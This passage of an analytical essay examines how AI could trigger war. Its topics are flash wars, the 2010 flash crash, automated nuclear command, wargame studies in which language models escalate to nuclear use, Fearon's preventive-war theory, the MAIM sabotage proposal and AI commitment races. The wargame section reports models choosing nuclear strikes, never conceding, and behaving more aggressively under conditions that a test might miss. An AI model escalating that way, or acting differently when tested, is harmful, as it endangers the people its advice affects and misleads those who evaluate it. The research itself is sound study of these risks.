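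Critch accepts that better detectors would make a flash war less likely. But he thinks the false alarm is only half of the cause, and the other half is that each side deters threats with threats of its own and has no good way to calm a crisis. That makes a flash war a structural risk as well as an accident. He adds that a slower war would give peacemakers more chances, but could still end in disaster if both sides reluctantly kept building deadlier robots.

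The story's weakest assumption is that both countries would order all-out retaliation based on one report. The larger nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines partly to avoid having to do this. A country that can still strike back after being hit can wait until it is sure it was attacked.

### The 2010 flash crash

The name "flash war" recalls the flash crash in the American stock market, the best-known real case of automated systems causing harm by reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9 percent down on the day, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. According to a report American regulators published that September, an investment fund had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

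High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This increased the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Other buyers withdrew, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. Economists still disagree about how much the fund's program contributed, and a London trader later admitted to placing fake orders that day.

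In one way, the crash is more worrying than Critch's story, because it didn't need a malfunction. The programs did roughly what their owners had designed them to do, and the trouble came from how they interacted. The owners couldn't have discovered the problem by testing each program separately. Two rival armies would have the same difficulty, since neither would let the other test its software.

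A war between automated forces would be harder to stop than the crash was. The futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. In a war, no one has the authority to pause both sides, and a missile strike can't be undone. Traders could also protect themselves by switching off their programs, whereas an army that did so might be defenceless. But ships and aircraft take hours to move into position, which gives governments time that the traders didn't have. The crash is therefore a better guide to clashes between drones or hacking systems that are already in contact than to the start of a nuclear war.

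### Nuclear command and the Soviet "dead hand"

A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine could take less than half as long. In that time, satellites and radar must detect it, officers must assess the warning, and the president must choose a response and send the order. Analysts often estimate that an American president would have less than ten minutes to choose. Even an AI that controls no missiles could influence that choice by assessing the warning or drawing up the options.

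Soviet leaders worried that an attack might kill them before they could order a counterattack. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the "dead hand". Leaders would activate it during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the military command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

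The dead hand is only partly a precedent for automating launch decisions, though Rendall and colleagues call it one. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The system may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew their country would retaliate even if they died had less reason to act on a doubtful warning.

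Rendall and colleagues suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state with few missiles and one vulnerable command centre has more reason than a superpower to fear that a single attack will leave it unable to respond. Automation could also make such a state's threats more believable, since an enemy couldn't hope that a frightened leader would back down. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them.

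North Korea has already moved in this direction, at least on paper. Under a law it passed in 2022, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers command of its nuclear forces. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch the strike. Either way, the country has promised to respond when its leaders may be unable to check what has happened. A weaker state is also likely to have fewer satellites and radars to help it recognise a false alarm.

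### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun to use language models for planning, so researchers have tested how the models behave in wargames. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, in which eight invented countries interacted for 14 simulated days. In each run, one model played all eight countries, and each day every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each one ten times in each of three starting situations.

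All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. When the game began without a conflict, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. They made up 7 percent of the actions of GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4-Base once justified an attack by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, but later studies followed the experiment's approach.

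Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model and found that simple changes made it much less aggressive. When they told it to write down ways to reduce risk before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and its nuclear attacks stopped. Making its answers less random reduced the score by up to 48 percent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. However, they tested only one model and didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their other goals, which matters because an army might not keep an instruction that made its AI safer but caused it to lose.

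Payne's experiment shows how that could happen. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 20 of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 16 games escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

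In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained, and it lost all four that it played against other models. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. A test without a deadline would therefore have made it look safer than it was. Threats also often failed to stop opponents, who de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

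Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that an accident then escalated. In one of those, GPT-5.2 had ordered what it described as strikes "strictly limited to military targets". This is the closest the experiments come to Critch's story, although the accident followed a deliberate decision to use nuclear weapons.

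The game's rules help explain these results. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory, and territory decided the winner, regardless of how many people survived. Payne also based the two countries loosely on the Cold War superpowers and told the models that one leader was unpredictable. The sample was only 21 games, and no humans played for comparison.

The models' training may encourage escalation too. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that experts have written much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

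In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three older OpenAI models. In the scenario, American warships met Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and an American AI weapon then misfired and killed some of the Chinese crew. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4o matched them on only nine. The results are more mixed than Payne's description of the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless someone fired at them, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. The players that the models simulated behaved much the same whether the instructions described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

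A larger test produced less alarming results than Payne's. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed responses to 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose to use nuclear weapons most often, did so in only 1.9 percent of its answers. But a crisis involves many decisions, and if each of 30 decisions carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use would be 44 percent.

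The models' answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also cite another experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A general who asked for advice only once could not tell how much of it depended on the wording, the language or chance.

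These experiments can't show how likely a real war is, because the models had none of the secret intelligence, allies and arguing advisers that a real leader has. But they are good evidence that a model that acts with restraint in one test may not do so in a different situation. That matters for a military that plans to test its AI in peacetime and rely on it in a crisis.

### How AI could make crises safer

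AI could also help prevent wars that begin by mistake. Rendall and colleagues note that it might be less prone to the emotions and faulty reasoning that distort human decisions, and that it could help countries monitor arms agreements. For example, a system that compared satellite and radar data within seconds might have dismissed the 1983 alarm before it reached Petrov. In the earlier calculation, reducing false alarms from one every ten years to one every hundred would fully offset a drop from 99 to 90 percent in the share that people catch.

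Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If they have ten minutes to respond to a warning and their staff need six to assess it, an AI that did the same work in one minute would leave them nine minutes to decide instead of four. But they would keep that time only if their rival didn't use AI to attack faster. Under competitive pressure, leaders could accept even shorter deadlines because AI lets them assess warnings more quickly.

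Nobody can train or test a warning system on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Developers have to rely on simulations, which may leave out whatever causes the next false alarm. Rendall and colleagues add that AI may overlook things people understand intuitively, and that an enemy could deliberately mislead it. Leaders might also trust a system more as its record improved. If the system had raised no false alarms for 20 years, an officer in Petrov's position would find it much harder to disbelieve the first one.

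AI is most likely to help when it gives people another source of evidence. A second system that uses different sensors can expose an error in the first. If a government instead uses AI to replace separate teams and sensors with a single assessment, it may get fewer false alarms but lose its best chance of recognising those that still occur.

### Current practice and promises

Armed forces already let machines make some decisions about using force. Air defence systems such as Patriot can fire automatically when missiles arrive too quickly for a crew to respond. In Ukraine, after jamming cuts their radio link, some attack drones steer themselves over the last part of the route to a target that a person has already chosen. American policy, as revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

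Language models are mostly used for advice. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that the models were already shaping strategists' discussions. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer who asks a model how to deter Russia after its troops move. Some wargames also use AI to play the enemy. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes an Arctic wargame in which players from NATO countries faced a Russian team run by AI. The AI was a convincing opponent and put real pressure on them.

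According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has them. The most important statement came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the United States and China had said so together.

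That statement isn't a treaty, and it includes no way to check whether either side is keeping to it. Governments can use satellites to count missile silos, but not to find out what software runs in a command bunker. Still, the promise is easy to keep, because leaders rarely want to give up their own power over nuclear weapons. They are more likely to break it if they fear an attack that would kill them or destroy their forces before they could respond.

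The statement's narrow scope is a bigger weakness. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision itself. A government could therefore let AI detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response without breaking its promise, as long as a person gave the order. The second version of Critch's flash war would not break that promise either.

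## How fear of being overtaken could lead to attack

A government may also start a war on purpose because it expects to be weaker later, which political scientists call preventive war. Leaders need only believe that their position is about to get much worse, without the faulty sensor or runaway exchange between drones that could cause accidental escalation. A rival's progress towards superintelligence could convince them of that.

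### Why rivals don't simply make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so it's puzzling that sensible governments ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the best-known treatment of this puzzle and gives an example in which two players must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of 100, minus 20), and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

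One obstacle to a deal is that each side knows things the other doesn't. If both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a war, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. For example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that no longer existed, and Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons.

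AI gives governments more to hide. A state that has found a way into its rival's power grid can't prove it without showing the rival what to repair. Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack might have crippled one side before a confrontation, so both could go to war expecting to win.

A deal is also harder to reach if attacking first improves a side's chances. Suppose two players are dividing $100, fighting costs each of them $20, and whoever strikes first has an 80 percent chance of winning the whole sum. Each player expects $60 from a surprise attack, and no split gives both of them that much. Fearon compares the players to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace, but who can't trust each other not to shoot them in the back. He doubts that a first-strike advantage alone causes many wars. He thinks it more often makes other disputes more dangerous, by leaving fewer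 deals that both sides would keep.

Some prizes, such as a throne, may also seem impossible to divide. Fearon finds this a less convincing explanation for war, because states can usually offer money or concessions on something else. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem in such cases is that nobody can enforce the promises. Sole control of superintelligence might look indivisible too. Its owner could promise to share the benefits, but nobody could enforce that promise.

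### Promises that a rising power can't guarantee

Fearon thinks preventive war comes from this inability to make binding promises. For example, two states might divide something worth 1 per period, such as influence over a region, for ten periods. A war does damage worth 0.5 in total to each state, and the winner gets everything from then on. One state currently has a 50 percent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5 to it. But its chance of winning will fall after the first period and never recover.

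The rising state can try to keep the peace by conceding everything at stake in the first period, which is worth 1. Assume that the declining state then gets a share equal to its new chance of winning, because it's no longer strong enough to demand more.

| Chance of winning after the fall | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 percent | 4.5 | 1 + 9 × 0.45 = 5.05 | Wait |
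| 10 percent | 4.5 | 1 + 9 × 0.10 = 1.9 | Attack |

The declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall below about 39 percent. In Fearon's version, the rising state demands slightly more because it knows its rival wants to avoid the losses a war would bring. Here, that would lower the value of peace by up to 0.5, which would not change either choice but would make the first very close.

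Even if the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent, there is a deal that suits both sides. If they split what is at stake equally in every period, each gets 5, more than either expects from fighting. But once the rising state is stronger, it can demand nine tenths of everything, and no court can stop it. Even if it sincerely promises restraint in the first period, it may find good reasons to break that promise in the second.

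A declining state may therefore attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia could have pushed Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, out of the Balkans without attacking anyone, and it couldn't credibly promise not to. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war but probably didn't cause the war by itself. Erik Gartzke objects more generally in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance also plays a part.

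A state's losses from fighting matter as much as the size of its fall. In the 10 percent case, the declining state would wait if its losses from a war were more than 3.1 instead of 0.5. A nuclear war would cause it far greater losses than that, but attacking with a computer virus might cause very small ones. Whether a state tries to stop a rival's AI project may therefore depend on whether it can do so with small losses.

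### A sudden lead in AI

Most shifts in power are slow enough for the declining state to adjust, but an intelligence explosion might not be. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an AI that does world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Its developer runs 10,000 copies, and together they design the next generation of AI without human help. If this made progress only ten times as fast overall, ten years of AI development would take one year. (Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, a data company.)

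If the United States began such a process and China, now about six months behind, began it six months later, China's lag would grow to about five years of ordinary progress. Chinese leaders might then see themselves as the state whose chance falls to 10 percent. At today's pace, a six-month lag looks more like a fall to 45 percent.

The United States could promise not to exploit its lead, but a later president could break the promise. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney thinks that both of Fearon's obstacles, especially the difficulty of making credible promises, create a significant risk of war before any state has superintelligence. One remedy he suggests is an AI that is unwilling to help its country disempower others. This would reassure China only if Chinese inspectors could confirm that the AI was unwilling and that the Americans couldn't retrain it.

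Another remedy comes from Fearon's model, in which a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength to avoid attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes did this by letting the others take some too. An AI leader could similarly share chips or models, though it would give up part of the lead it had raced to get.

All of this assumes that governments take superintelligence seriously. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the premises behind the idea that China would act to stop an American superintelligence project. The first is that China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power. If Chinese leaders expect only slower growth and weaker exports, they have much less reason to risk a war.

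### Taiwan

Taiwan is a likely place for these fears to turn into fighting. China claims the island, the United States sells it arms, and the AI industry depends on the island's largest chipmaker, TSMC. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war.

Fearon's account helps explain why a compromise over the factories would be difficult. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. When the thing in dispute is a source of power, a concession weakens whoever makes it in the next dispute. A deal that gave Beijing control of TSMC's factories would have the same effect, because the factories would help decide who led in AI.

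China might also see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to slow the United States down. A blockade would cut off most new chips for American data centres, though the chips already there would keep working. China would lose less because it gets more of its computing power from chips it makes itself, although its smugglers would also lose their supply of Nvidia chips. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced chips at home, partly to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and this should eventually make a blockade less useful. Until then, Beijing might think it had only a few years left in which a blockade would work, which would give it another preventive motive.

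Taiwan's chip factories are a poor reason for China to invade, because it probably could not run them. They depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on foreign parts and engineers, and Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines remotely. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the AI boom, so a war could start there for reasons that have little to do with chips.

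AI could still affect who would win. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND, Fearon writes that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. But overall he guesses that AI would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross ground where sensors and drones can find them. To invade Taiwan, they would have to cross more than 130 kilometres of sea.

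### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Both countries rely on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. A government that expected to lose this ability would have a much stronger reason to act early. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways that AI might remove it. AI might track submarines that are now hidden in the ocean, find every mobile missile launcher on land, or make missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike.

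Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to do any of this reliably. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy nearly all of its nuclear forces at almost the same moment. If the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 submarines, launchers and aircraft, the chance of destroying all of them is only 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent each, there is still about a 10 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy several cities. Nobody can rehearse such an attack, so the attacker couldn't be sure the 99.9 percent figure was right.

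These figures are based on the assumption that each weapon's fate is independent of the others'. But a cyberattack on the command system might disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He also thinks states can protect their command systems by keeping them off outside networks and using random codes printed on paper. He is less certain of this, saying only that he would be surprised if there were no clever ways to secure the communications.

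The defender could also change its forces once it saw the danger. It could add decoys, or move missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels can't follow. If the attacker's missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them into the enemy's cities in advance. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

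Some of these responses could be as frightening as the problem. A bomb hidden in a foreign port might preserve deterrence, but someone could find it, steal it or set it off by mistake. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore the ability to launch a second strike could bring new dangers.

If he is right, losing the AI race would be much less disastrous for a nuclear power than it sounds. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very risky to invade. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country defending its own survival may accept more risk than a richer country that cares less about the outcome.

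Rendall and colleagues object that asking whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon partly anticipates this objection. He thinks that if AI can do anything physics allows, there's no way to plan for it and nothing to gain from racing, because no government could be trusted with such power. But AI wouldn't need to be all-powerful to cause a war. A leader who wrongly believed his missiles would soon be useless might attack, and in a crisis even a modest improvement in first-strike weapons could make both sides quicker to fire.

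### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think states can use the fear of being overtaken to keep each other in check. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state makes a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project first. They would have reason to do so because a state that kept control of its superintelligence could dominate them, and one that lost control would put everyone in danger.

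The threat is to the AI project, at least to begin with. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions that a state could take against a rival:

| Stage | What the attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Steal the trained model, secretly spoil its training, or make chips fail more often |
| Open cyberattack | Shut down data centres or power plants, or delete code |
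| Physical attack | Strike data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state probably wouldn't need missile strikes to stop a rival's AI project, because training runs are fragile and developers' security is poor. The leading state also couldn't easily protect its own project. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or insiders could still sabotage it. The paper therefore concludes that the AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), much as the two superpowers were in a state of mutual assured destruction (MAD) once both had enough missiles.

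The arrangement would need a good deal of openness to remain stable. Each side would have to know that the other was willing to sabotage a project, and what it would do at each stage, so that neither mistook a cyberattack on one data centre for the start of a general war. Each would also need to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They also want governments to put large data centres far from cities and to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

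### Whether the threat would work

The most direct criticism is in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by Michael Mazarr, restates its main objections. One is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't believable. Another is that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

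Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer the first objection. A state wouldn't have to hit hundreds of targets if spoiling a few important training runs was enough, and it could threaten something other than data centres. But the developer could repair the damage and start again. It could also keep copies of a finished model in many places, so an attack on the data centre that trained it might come too late.

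Whether a state gains by attacking to delay a rival depends on how much it would lose by doing so. Suppose a state receives a payoff of 0.5 in each period while it is level with its rival and 0.1 after falling behind. Each period of delay is then worth 0.4. A secret cyberattack that delays the rival by one period is worthwhile if the state loses only 0.1 by carrying it out, and the state may be able to repeat it. A missile strike that delays the rival by five periods is worth 2, so it makes sense only if the loss from retaliation would be smaller than that. Between nuclear powers, the loss could easily be far larger. Sabotage is therefore a plausible way to slow a rival down, but a much less plausible way to stop it permanently.

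The lack of a clear point at which to attack is harder to fix. The most natural point is the start of fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as the main route to a monopoly on power. But automation can arrive one task at a time, and Rendall and colleagues think AI coding tools may already show its early stages. A state that attacks early risks a war over what looks like ordinary software development, but by the time it has proof, its rival may already have won.

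Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage partly because training runs often fail anyway, so the victim may not realise it was attacked. But a victim that blames its own engineers will try again. To deter a rival, a state must let it know that its project can be sabotaged, and that would help the rival find and close the gap in its security.

Other critics are doubtful. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needed changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published an essay the same month titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to delay superintelligence and push rivals towards inspections, and they don't claim it would last for decades. Sabotage that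 delayed superintelligence by only a few years could still serve that purpose if the two sides used the time to reach an agreement.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM, which requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. They want to deter attacks by making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive them. Which approach is safer depends largely on how bad it would be to come second. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, a rival that can't sabotage the leader can safely wait. If coming second would mean losing everything, protecting the leader's data centres could leave a rival with only more violent ways to stop the leader.

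### Why leaders might not attack

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, points out that leaders with a motive to attack must also decide that attacking would leave them better off than the alternatives. China, for instance, might be content to wait for the United States to build AGI, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage the research that China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI that belonged to a private company.

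Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and many officials may dismiss it as science fiction. It's also hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. The best-known strikes on weapons programmes, such as Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025, hit countries without nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but let China test its first bomb in 1964.

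These reasons would carry less weight if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a serious risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, although missiles in the Soviet Union could already reach American cities. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written by proponents of MAIM, asks Americans to imagine that Beijing had overtaken their laboratories and was close to building an AI that could improve itself. Washington seems less likely to tolerate that than a rival's chatbots.

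*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that would push a state towards preventive war. According to Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the findings suggest that an attack is most likely if leaders believe in very powerful AI. Clark sees a dilemma, because warning governments about superintelligence could make them more likely to attack. The risk also depends on what they hear about the consequences. A leader who hears only that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world has a reason to strike, but also hearing that his submarines would probably still deter an invasion gives him a good reason to wait.

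## What changes when AI systems bargain with each other

Governments that want to avoid such a war have to bargain with their rivals, and they may let AI systems do much of the bargaining. Companies could do the same with suppliers and competitors. An AI negotiator could compare thousands of possible deals in the time a diplomat takes to read one. It might also be able to make promises that people can't, as well as threats that nobody can call off.

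*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways interactions between AI systems could go wrong. In miscoordination, AI systems want the same thing but get in each other's way. In conflict, they want different things and miss a deal that would have left them all better off. In collusion, they cooperate when people would rather they competed.

Hammond and colleagues trained two language models to drive and showed how they could fail to coordinate. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as Americans do, and the other to the left, as Indians do. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Systems that can talk to each other should be able to solve most problems of this kind by agreeing on a convention.

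Talking helps less in a conflict, because each side may gain by lying or holding out. In a test called GovSim, which Hammond and colleagues also describe, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the best models prevented the resource's collapse only 54 percent of the time.

### Two commitments that collide

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose two powers' AI systems, A and B, are in a similar dispute over a shipping lane. The scores below come from *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which calls this game Snowdrift.

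| | B gives way | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A stands firm** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If A is sure that B will stand firm, A does better by giving way, since it then gets 1 instead of 0. B can therefore win by locking itself into standing firm and making sure that A knows it, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. But A can do the same, and if both lock themselves in before either sees what the other has done, they both get 0.

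Let *q* be the probability that the other system stands firm. Standing firm then scores 5(1 − *q*) on average, and giving way scores 3(1 − *q*) + *q*. These averages are equal when *q* = ⅔, so if each system stands firm two times out of three, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. They then clash 44 percent of the time, and each averages about 1.7, compared with 3 if both always gave way.

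Both systems are more careful when a clash would be more destructive. If a clash leaves each with −7 instead of 0, each stands firm only one time in five, and they clash 4 percent of the time. But over 17 such disputes, the chance of at least one clash would be about 50 percent.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that AI systems will rush to commit themselves before they understand the consequences. He is mainly concerned with agents that choose actions only by their expected results. Such an agent doesn't consider whether someone has deliberately made its options bad, so it will give in to a threat whenever it expects resisting to turn out worse. It could protect itself by committing in advance to ignore threats. But if its rival had already committed to carrying them out, the agent would refuse to give in and the rival would do what it had threatened.

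A very capable AI would presumably see this danger, but committing first would still give it an advantage. A waiting period might help. If commitments became binding only a day after both sides had announced them, each system could see that they conflicted and withdraw its own. Each might still wait for the other to withdraw first, so the delay would work best with a rule for settling such standoffs.

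People could also keep the ability to cancel what their AI had promised or threatened. Hammond and colleagues point out that this makes the AI's commitments less believable, which gives a power a reason to take people out of the decision. Believable commitments can also help criminals. For example, more victims would pay a ransomware gang if it could prove that it would restore their files.

### Promises the other side can check

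Fearon attributes war partly to rivals being unable to prove what they know or guarantee that they will keep their promises. AI might help with both. Hammond and colleagues suggest that an AI could commit to erasing private information, which a human inspector can't do. A state with a secret way into its rival's power grid could let such an AI confirm that the method worked and then forget the details. If both sides trusted the AI, the rival could take the threat seriously without learning what to repair.

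Readable code could make promises easier to trust. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts that in 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the shipping dispute, each power might submit this program: "Give way if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, stand firm." Both then give way and get 3. If B alone switches to a program that always stands firm, it gets 0, and if it switches to one that always gives way, it gets 1. Neither side can gain by changing its program on its own, so this is a "program equilibrium".

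Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would both stand firm if one contained an extra space. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study programs that reason about each other instead. One of them cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate, although it might seem likely that each would wait for the other.

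A result in logic called Löb's theorem explains why. Roughly, if you can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then it does have a proof. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that both will cooperate, so such a proof would make both cooperate. The proof therefore exists, and programs that search for long enough will find it. For the same reason, two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting, although their rule sounds friendlier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs of what happens in every pairing of eight such programs.

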